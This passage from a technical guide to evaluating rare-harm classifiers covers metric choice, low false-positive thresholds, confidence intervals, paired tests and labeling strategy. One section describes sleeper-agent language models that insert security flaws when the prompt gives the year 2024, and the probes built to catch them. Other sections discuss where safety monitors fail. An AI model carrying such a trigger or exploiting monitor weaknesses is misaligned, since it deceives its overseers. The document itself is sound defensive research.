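The second theorem follows from this. Suppose a classifier ranks a harmless text just above a harmful one, and someone corrects the mistake by swapping them. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but average precision rises more if the pair is near the top. In an invented ranking of ten texts, − + + + − + − − − −, there are two such mistakes:

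| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.792 | 0.646 |
| Swap the 1st and 2nd texts | 0.833 | 0.771 |
| Swap the 5th and 6th texts | 0.833 | 0.679 |

Average precision gives extra weight to high-scoring texts, whatever the base rate. Neither theorem implies that it gives extra weight to the rare class.

The third theorem shows that optimizing for average precision can be unfair when groups have different base rates. It assumes that the classifier's scores are calibrated for the group with less harm. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the swap that most improves average precision almost always involves two texts from the group with more harm. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the small random change in scores that most improved average precision. Ranking improved in the 5% group but got worse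 in the 1% group. When they chose changes by AUROC instead, ranking improved in both groups.

Their tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias grew as the base rates moved apart. The same bias could affect evaluations of a harm classifier if harm is much more common in one language than in another. Average precision over all the texts might then favor a training set that helps only with the language with more harm, so evaluators should also report results for each language.

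Arp and colleagues are right that a high AUROC gives little indication of what fraction of flags will be correct. But McDermott and colleagues point out that this does not make AUROC worse for comparing two classifiers, because its value for comparison depends on which improvements raise the metric most. They recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful, when the intended use is unknown or when several groups must benefit equally. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the main problem and fairness between groups is not a concern.

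Rarity still matters indirectly. If reviewers have little time and harm is rare, the team must use a strict threshold, so mistakes among the highest-scoring texts matter most. For example, a classifier could rank 0.1% of the harmless texts above every harmful one but otherwise be perfect. Its AUROC would be 0.999. At a base rate of 0.1%, however, its average precision would be only 0.31, and fewer than half of the texts it flagged would be harmful until it had found nearly all the harmful ones. Average precision reflects this problem for reviewers much more than AUROC does. If a miss would be catastrophic and the classifier is followed by a second check that takes few resources, the team would use a lenient threshold instead, and average precision would emphasize the wrong mistakes.

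Average precision also needs a stated base rate, or the calibrated version already described. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks and found that their order by AUPRC changed somewhat between a balanced test set and one with ten negatives per positive. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both AUROC, because even a low false-positive rate can produce many false positives, and AUPRC, because it measures the best precision at a given recall. The paper instead uses the highest recall at which the share of flags that are wrong stays below a limit. This suits a team whose reviewers will tolerate only a limited number of false alarms per correct flag, as long as the test results reflect the real base rate.

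### Why averaging precision is a problem

Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, raise a different objection to average precision, which applies at any base rate. They argue that an ordinary average of precision values makes no sense. Suppose precision is 100% at one threshold and 1% at another, for an average of 50.5%. To find one harmful text, reviewers would have to read one flagged text at the first threshold and 100 at the second. The average is 50.5 flagged texts per harmful one, which corresponds to a precision of about 2%.

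Their solution is to rescale precision and recall before drawing the curve:

precision gain = (P − b) / ((1 − b)P)

recall gain = (R − b) / ((1 − b)R)

Precision gain and recall gain are each 0 when the original precision or recall equals the base rate, and 1 when it is perfect. Flagging everything gives a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 on any test set. Ordinary averages are meaningful on the gain scale, and the area under the gain curve is directly related to a classifier's expected F1 score over a range of thresholds. Flach and Kull report that the area under the usual precision-recall curve can easily favor classifiers with a lower expected F1.

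Substituting the formula for precision reduces precision gain to 1 − F/R, where F is the false positive rate and R is recall, so it does not depend on the base rate. Recall gain does. At a base rate of 0.1%, a recall of only 1% gives a recall gain of 0.90, so nine-tenths of the curve's horizontal axis covers thresholds at which the classifier misses at least 99% of the harm. Flach and Kull's criticism of averaging is sound, but their replacement gives most of its weight to thresholds that few safety teams would choose.

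### Why low false-positive rates decide

At a base rate of 0.1%, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 5% cannot have a precision above 2%, even if it finds every harmful output. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 9%, and with 0.1% it is 50%. Metrics that average over the whole ROC curve are almost unaffected by performance at such low false-positive rates. Rates below 0.1% cover one thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis, so even a recall of zero throughout that range would lower the area under the curve (AUROC) by at most 0.001.

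Anthropic's 2024 probes for "sleeper agents" show how much an excellent AUROC can leave out. Sleeper agents are language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. To build a probe, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on two short exchanges in which an AI was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, one where it answered "yes" and one where it answered "no". They used the difference in activity as a direction and scored each new prompt by its position along that direction.

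Several of these probes had an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for coding prompts and ordinary questions and reported the worse result, so that good performance on easy harmless prompts would not obscure a weakness on harder ones. The main probe had a recall of 0.26 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 0.89 at 1% and 0.97 at 5%. The next table shows what these rates imply for a million prompts with a base rate of 0.1%.

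| False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful prompts caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 256 | 999 | 20.4% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 895 | 9,990 | 8.2% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 968 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

AUROC doesn't depend on how many flags a team can review. This classifier is good for a team that can review 10,000, since it will catch almost nine-tenths of the harmful prompts, but a team that can review only about 1,000 will miss three-quarters of them.

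Partial AUROC is a closer fit, but its value depends on the range of false-positive rates it covers. Connecting the three points with straight lines gives an average recall of about 0.85 over false-positive rates from 0 to 5%, and about 0.53 from 0 to 1%. Four-fifths of the wider range lies above 1%, so the 0.85 figure mainly describes thresholds that produce at least ten false alarms per harmful prompt caught.

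In the probe experiments, the best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions had an AUROC of 0.953, which suggests that the trigger's effect on the model's activations was unusually easy to detect. Anthropic cautions that the training used to create sleeper agents may have caused this, and that probes might work less well on models that became deceptive in other ways.

Comparing classifiers at low false-positive rates can also show differences between ones that otherwise look equal. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares a guardrail with two fine-tuned versions of it, using 105 requests that a language model had answered instead of refusing.

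| False-positive rate | Original | First fine-tuned version | Second fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 47% | 60% |
| 1% | 24% | 89% | 88% |
| 2% | 45% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% | 97% |

The two fine-tuned versions perform equally well at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, the second catches about 14 more of the 105 requests than the first, while at 2% the first catches about five more. Which version is better therefore depends on how many false alarms the team can accept. Fine-tuning clearly helped, since the original guardrail catches only 68% of the requests even at a false-positive rate of 10%.

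### When scores bunch at the extremes

A strict threshold helps only if the classifier gives different scores to its correct and incorrect flags. Some guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict do not. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guardrail with ResponseGuard, a smaller one that gives a score immediately. Both check text and images. Their F1 scores were close. The reasoning guardrail scored 76.6% on replies and 78.7% on prompts, while ResponseGuard scored 77.3% and 75.9%.

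99.8% of the reasoning guardrail's scores were practically 0 or 1. When Na limited its false-positive rate to 1%, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level. If it had caught 80% of the harmful texts before, it would now have caught about 8%. Recall fell because a threshold cannot separate texts with the same score. If 5% of harmless texts score exactly 1, any threshold that flags something will flag at least that 5%.

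Na tested only one reasoning guardrail and gives no matching recall for ResponseGuard, so the result does not show how far apart the two are at 1%. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Reasoning's Razor* by running the same models with and without reasoning. One was an 8-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned to detect unsafe prompts and replies. It was more accurate with reasoning, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, its average recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

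The researchers traced the lower recall at strict thresholds to models growing more confident in wrong answers as they reasoned. In one case, a model's estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Reasoning generally improved AUROC too, so a team that chose by accuracy or AUROC would have picked the reasoning version despite its lower recall.

The pattern had exceptions. On one test of whether answers matched their sources, again at a 1% false-positive rate, a larger model had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. Recall also depends on how a team obtains the scores. Without reasoning, the same larger model had an average recall of 30.6% on safety tests when the score was the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe", but only 10.0% when the score was its stated confidence from 0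 to 100. A comparison of training sets is therefore fair only if the team obtains scores from both classifiers in the same way. The team can plot the scores to see whether they bunch at the extremes.

### A short reporting set

Some recent papers report more than F1. Choi and colleagues add recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. For prompts in their own test set, recall is 86.2% at the 1% rate. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial moderation service, reports recall, the false-positive rate, AUROC, and precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

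To compare two training sets for rare harm, a team can score both classifiers on the same labeled texts and report:

1. the number of positives and negatives, and where the negatives came from;
2. recall at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, naming before the test the rate that will decide the comparison;
3. precision and flags per 1,000 outputs at each of those rates, for the expected base rate and the lowest plausible one;
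4. recall for each kind of harm, and the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless text;
5. the ROC curves, with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale so that the low rates are visible.

If the curves cross near the deciding rate, the team should also report each classifier's expected loss for several values of k. The team can then add AUROC and F1 so readers can compare the results with older papers, but it should state the base rate and threshold used for F1.

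## Telling a real gap from chance

Two equally good classifiers will rarely get identical scores, because a test set is a sample of the texts they could be used on. Chance matters most when harm is rare. A random sample of 10,000 outputs with a base rate of 0.1% contains about ten positives. If a classifier catches eight of ten, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

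Precision at a low base rate depends on the number of false positives, which is similarly small. The next table assumes a test with 10,000 negatives, a recall of exactly 80% and a base rate of 0.1%. Its ranges are 95% intervals.

| False positives | False-positive rate | Plausible range | Precision | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–0.04% | 100% | 68–100% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003–0.06% | 89% | 59–99.7% |
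| 5 | 0.05% | 0.02–0.12% | 62% | 41–83% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.12–0.31% | 29% | 21–40% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.81–1.21% | 7.4% | 6.2–9.0% |

If a test finds only five false positives, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from a third of the measured rate to more than twice that rate. With 100, it is probably within about 20% of the measured rate. Better classifiers produce fewer false positives, so they need larger test sets to measure the rate equally precisely.

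### Exact intervals and the 3/n rule

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. The Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact interval for a proportion, contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed count. Its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the equations and use them to bound how often a language model responds harmfully to a given prompt.

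The case of zero errors has a simple solution. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero errors in n trials are therefore consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3/n. This 95% limit is one-sided, so it puts the whole 5% at the upper end. A two-sided interval, like those in the table, puts 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n.

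A classifier that flags none of 150 negatives may still have a false-positive rate of 2%. With a recall of 95% and a base rate of 0.1%, its precision could then be as low as 5%, even though its precision on the test set was 100%.

Many papers instead use the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation fails on small tests. With zero errors, the standard error is also zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and suggests certainty. In their simulations with 100 examples, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, since the exact interval tends to be somewhat too wide. For 0 of 150, all three have an upper limit of 2.4% or 2.5%, so the choice among them matters little here.

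*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin of error as a fraction of the rate. A margin of one percentage point is useless for a rate of 0.1%. Estimating a rare event's rate to within 20% of its value takes about 96 observed events, and at that count, the common interval methods give similar results.

An interval for precision at a reference base rate should reflect uncertainty in both recall and the false-positive rate. Bowyer and colleagues get intervals for F1 by simulating many plausible sets of the four confusion-matrix counts. Evaluators can similarly draw thousands of plausible pairs of recall and false-positive rate, convert each pair to precision at the reference base rate, and report the middle 95% of the results. If the test had no false positives, the lower end of this interval is more informative, because the upper end depends heavily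 on what the method assumes before seeing data.

### Anthropic's nuclear-content classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that detects conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it from a list of risk indicators from the US National Nuclear Security Administration and generated synthetic prompts to test it. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic says it used hundreds of prompts, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300.

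The published figures imply that only about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. It got 3.8% of all prompts wrong and missed 5.2% of the harmful ones, which gives a base rate of about 73% (3.8/5.2). By the 3/n rule, the true false-positive rate could therefore be as high as about 3.7%, compared with 2% if half the prompts had been harmless.

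At an assumed base rate of 0.1%, precision could then be as low as 2.5%, or 39 false alarms for every correct flag. The classifier may be far better than this, but the test was too small to show it. Anthropic would need to test about 3,200 harmless conversations without a false alarm to establish a precision of at least 50% at that base rate, assuming the measured recall is right.

Even that calculation applies only to harmless conversations like those in the test. Anthropic has also run the classifier on a percentage of real traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, so its false-positive rate in use is above zero. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly recognized these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic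 judges that the classifier works well on real conversations but doesn't report how many flags were right or wrong, so outsiders can't calculate its precision.

### Testing two classifiers on the same texts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference between two classifiers on each text. The same texts are usually easy or hard for both classifiers, so taking differences removes much of the shared variation. Computing a separate interval for each classifier and checking whether the two overlap is a common mistake, because it ignores this shared variation.

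For recall and the false-positive rate, McNemar's test does this in four steps:

1. Run both classifiers on the same labeled texts, at thresholds chosen beforehand.
2. Separate the positives, which measure recall, from the negatives, which measure the false-positive rate.
3. Within each group, count the texts that only the first classifier got right and those that only the second got right. Ignore texts on which both were right or both were wrong.
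4. Calculate how often a fair coin would split that many disagreements at least as unevenly. This is the p-value.

The second step matters because a test on all the texts together compares accuracy, and when harm is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the harmless texts.

Suppose classifier A catches 170 of 200 positives and classifier B catches 160. If evaluators treated the results as coming from separate test sets, the p-value would be about 0.19. The paired result depends on how much the two classifiers' catches overlap:

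| Caught by both | Only by A | Only by B | By neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 18 | 8 | 22 | 0.076 |
| 159 | 11 | 1 | 29 | 0.006 |

Recall is the same in both rows, but only the second row is good evidence that A is better. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports recall without the number of disagreements.

If two classifiers disagree on only five outputs, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, because even a five-to-nothing split gives 0.0625. The difference between TWGuard's one false positive and its comparator's five has a p-value of at least 0.125, so it could easily be due to chance.

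Approximate versions of the test can mislead near the usual cutoff of 0.05. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) describes two language models that differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, but a computer can easily run it for larger numbers too.

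The expected number of disagreements also determines how large a test must be. Under the formula Kotawala gives, a test needs about 400 positives to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in recall if the classifiers disagree on 13% of the positives, and about 180 if they disagree on 6%. Telling a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 7,800 to 23,500 negatives, depending on how much the false positives overlap. Before running the test, evaluators should choose the smallest gap that would matter to them and use it to set the sample size.

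### Resampling both classifiers together

McNemar's test doesn't work for precision, because two classifiers flag different sets of texts, or for metrics such as average precision that use the scores themselves. A paired bootstrap can handle these metrics:

1. Draw texts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Draw positives and negatives separately to keep their numbers fixed.
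2. For every text drawn, take both classifiers' scores.
3. Calculate the metric for each classifier at the reference base rate, and record the difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Drawing separate samples for the two classifiers would lose the benefit of pairing.

Related texts, such as paraphrases of one prompt, several replies to it, or messages from one conversation, contain less information than the same number of unrelated texts. Evaluators should keep related texts in one cluster and draw whole clusters rather than individual texts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrased questions, and cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

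Treating related questions as independent can make the standard error much too small. Miller calculated standard errors for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating questions about the same passage as a cluster raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was only about as informative as one with 1,000 unrelated questions. The free software library *evalci* (2026) performs paired and clustered comparisons.

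Bootstrap resamples can't contain errors that were absent from the original test. If neither classifier flagged any negatives, every resample will have zero false positives, and both classifiers will have perfect precision. With so few errors, evaluators should rely on exact intervals.

### Four training sets and almost no misses

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research ran into this limit in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained four classifiers to detect whether a character gets injured in the next sentence of a story, when a language model writes that sentence. They trained one classifier only on ordinary story data. For the other three, they replaced some of that data with growing numbers of adversarial examples, meant to fool earlier versions, and kept every training set at 166,210 examples. People had written or edited about a third of the adversarial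 examples in the last set, and the language model GPT-3 had produced the rest by paraphrasing ones that people wrote.

The test set was unusually large: 2,447 of its 100,033 randomly generated continuations contained an injury. Even so, three of the classifiers missed only two injuries each, and the fourth missed three. The exact interval for the miss rate is 0.01% to 0.30% with two misses and 0.03% to 0.36% with three. By the paired formula, detecting a halving of the miss rate with 80% probability would require at least 19,000 positives, or nearly 800,000 labeled continuations at the same base rate.

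The same test measured false-positive rates precisely, because it had nearly 98,000 negatives. The rates ranged from 24.5% to 27.8%, and the intervals for the lowest and highest did not overlap. They are high because the researchers set very low thresholds, flagging any continuation that scored above about 0.002, to miss as few injuries as possible.

The adversarial examples did improve resistance to deliberate attacks, which the random continuations did not measure. In a different test, contractors rewrote texts to fool the classifiers, and each success took about twice as long against the version with the most adversarial training as against the version with none.

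Finding no detectable difference on the random continuations doesn't prove the classifiers were equally good. To support that claim, a team should decide in advance how large a difference would be unimportant, then check that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit.

### From two classifiers to two training sets

All these tests compare two finished classifiers. A claim about training data must also account for chance in training, such as the random order of the examples. Evaluators can measure this variation by training several classifiers on each dataset, each with a different random seed (the number that controls the order and other random choices).

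In an invented example, a team trains five classifiers on each of two datasets and measures recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Recall in five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 81%, 84%, 79%, 83%, 82% | 81.8% |
| Dataset 2 | 78%, 80%, 83%, 77%, 80% | 79.6% |

With one run of each, the team could have found anything from a seven-point lead for the first dataset to a four-point lead for the second. With five runs, the first dataset's estimated lead is 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 5.3 based on the variation between runs. The first dataset is probably better, but the evidence is weak. More training runs would reduce this uncertainty, but a larger test set would not remove it.

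Comparing many training sets can also make chance differences look real. Ten training sets make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05. Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match.

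*Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) includes a result that lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The study compared four pairs of models on 546 descriptions of symptoms. In one pair, Gemini alone was right on 17 descriptions and Grok alone on six. The p-value was 0.035 before Holm's correction and 0.104 after it, so the difference was no longer significant. A split of 51 to 22 between two other models remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.004. The uncorrected bootstrap interval for the difference between Gemini and Grok still excluded zero, so a team that reported only the interval would have claimed a difference. A team that names one deciding comparison before the test does not need a correction, as long as it treats the others as exploratory.

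### Where to spend the labels

Evaluators can estimate a classifier's precision from few labels, however rare harmful outputs are. They randomly sample the texts it flagged and have people label them. With 200 labels, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points.

Measuring recall takes far more labeling, because evaluators must also find the harmful outputs that the classifier missed. At a base rate of 0.1%, collecting 100 positives takes about 100,000 random outputs. Labeling them at 30 seconds each takes more than 800 hours. If the classifier caught 80 of the 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall would still run from 71% to 87%.

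In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited Bluesky's default moderation, which combines automated tools with human moderators, by labeling 1,000 posts that the service had flagged and 1,000 random posts. Annotators agreed that 83.7% of the flagged posts were harmful. Among the random posts, they found 27 harmful ones. The service had flagged six of these, a recall of 22%.

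That recall is uncertain, since the exact confidence interval for six of 27 runs from 9% to 42%. The sample still shows that the service misses most harm by the annotators' standard. It caught six of ten cases in the categories it labels mainly by machine, such as sexual images, and none of 17 in those it leaves mainly to human moderators, such as rudeness and threats.

The precision figure needs a different adjustment because Singh and colleagues sampled about 111 flagged posts from each of nine categories that differ greatly in size. "Porn" accounted for 71% of the labels in these categories, and annotators confirmed all 111 sampled posts. "Rude" accounted for 2% of the labels, and annotators confirmed 51% of the sampled posts. Precision is 84% when the categories count about equally, but weighting each by its actual number of labels raises it to about 95%, which is an estimate of the share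 of all labels in these categories that are correct.

The same principle can reduce the number of labels needed to estimate recall. Evaluators sort outputs into bands by a classifier's score, label a larger share of the outputs in the bands likely to contain harm, and weight each label by the number of outputs it represents. In this invented example, a classifier screens a million outputs and flags 2,000.

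| Score band | Outputs | Labeled | Harmful among those labeled | Outputs per label | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Just below the threshold | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| Low | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 330 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 800 out of 960, or 83%. Without weights, the estimate would be 200 out of 220, or 91%. A simple random sample of the same size, 4,500 outputs, would contain only four or five harmful ones.

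The lowest band still leaves recall uncertain. By the 3/n rule, zero harmful outputs among 3,000 are consistent with a rate as high as 0.1%, which would mean about 990 missed harmful outputs in that band. Recall could then be as low as 41%, even if the other two estimates were exact. Limiting the possible misses in the lowest band to 100 would take nearly 30,000 labels. Stratified sampling makes the estimate more precise but can't rule out harmful outputs that the classifier scores as safe.

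In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. They built a keyword filter with a recall of 33% and estimated how many toxic comments it missed. The best stratified design needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend dividing the texts into bands of equal size and labeling a small pilot sample from each band to decide where to add labels. Using more bands did not help when toxic comments were rarer, because each band had too few labels.

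A poor classifier can make stratified sampling inefficient but doesn't bias the estimate, since people supply the labels and the weights correct for uneven sampling. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) suggest either sampling evenly across the range of scores or using Neyman allocation, which assigns more labels to score bands that are large or contain a more even mix of harmful and harmless texts.

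To compare two classifiers, evaluators should build the bands from both classifiers' scores. They can rank the outputs by each classifier's score and assign each output to a band by the higher of its two ranks. If they used only one classifier's scores, most of the harm that only the other detects would fall in the lowest band, where few outputs get labels and each harmful one found has a huge weight.

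### Mistakes in the labels

Even a very large sample gives the wrong answer if the labels contain enough mistakes. Annotators make random slips as well as disagreeing over the definition of harm. If they accidentally label even a tiny share of the harmless texts as harmful, those texts can outnumber the real positives.

Suppose annotators labeled 1,000 texts in a test set of one million as harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. All 1,000 are harmful, but so are 999 of the texts labeled harmless, or 0.1% of them. A perfect classifier flags all 1,999 harmful texts, but the 999 that the annotators missed count as false positives, so its measured precision is 1,000 out of 1,999, or about 0.5.

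Labeling harmless texts as harmful lowers a classifier's measured recall rather than its precision. If a dataset has 1,000 harmful texts and 1 million harmless ones, and annotators label 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful, a perfect classifier flags only half of the texts labeled harmful, so its measured precision is 100% and its measured recall is 50%.

Harmful texts mislabeled as harmless can also distort a comparison. In the first example, suppose one classifier catches 95% of all harmful texts and another catches 60%, and both flag 0.05% of the truly harmless ones. The first catches more of the mislabeled texts, so its measured false-positive rate is 0.14%, compared with 0.11% for the second. Evaluators who matched the measured rates would give the better classifier an unnecessarily strict threshold.

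Error rates well above 0.1% are realistic. In the Bluesky study, the two main annotators disagreed about whether 173 of 2,000 posts (8.7%) were harmful. Missing context probably contributed, because annotators saw replies without the posts they answered. They confirmed 91% of the flagged posts that started a thread but only 72% of the flagged replies. In the Redwood study, the four classifiers together missed four different texts, only one of which the researchers considered a clear case of injury.

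Evaluators can correct measured precision by relabeling only the flagged texts, because it depends only on those labels. In the million-text example, relabeling 1,999 texts would restore the perfect classifier's precision to 100%. For recall, they should also relabel every text originally labeled harmful, without showing annotators the first label. The only harmful texts still uncounted are those that both the original annotators and the classifiers missed, and estimating their number requires carefully relabeling a random sample of the remaining texts.
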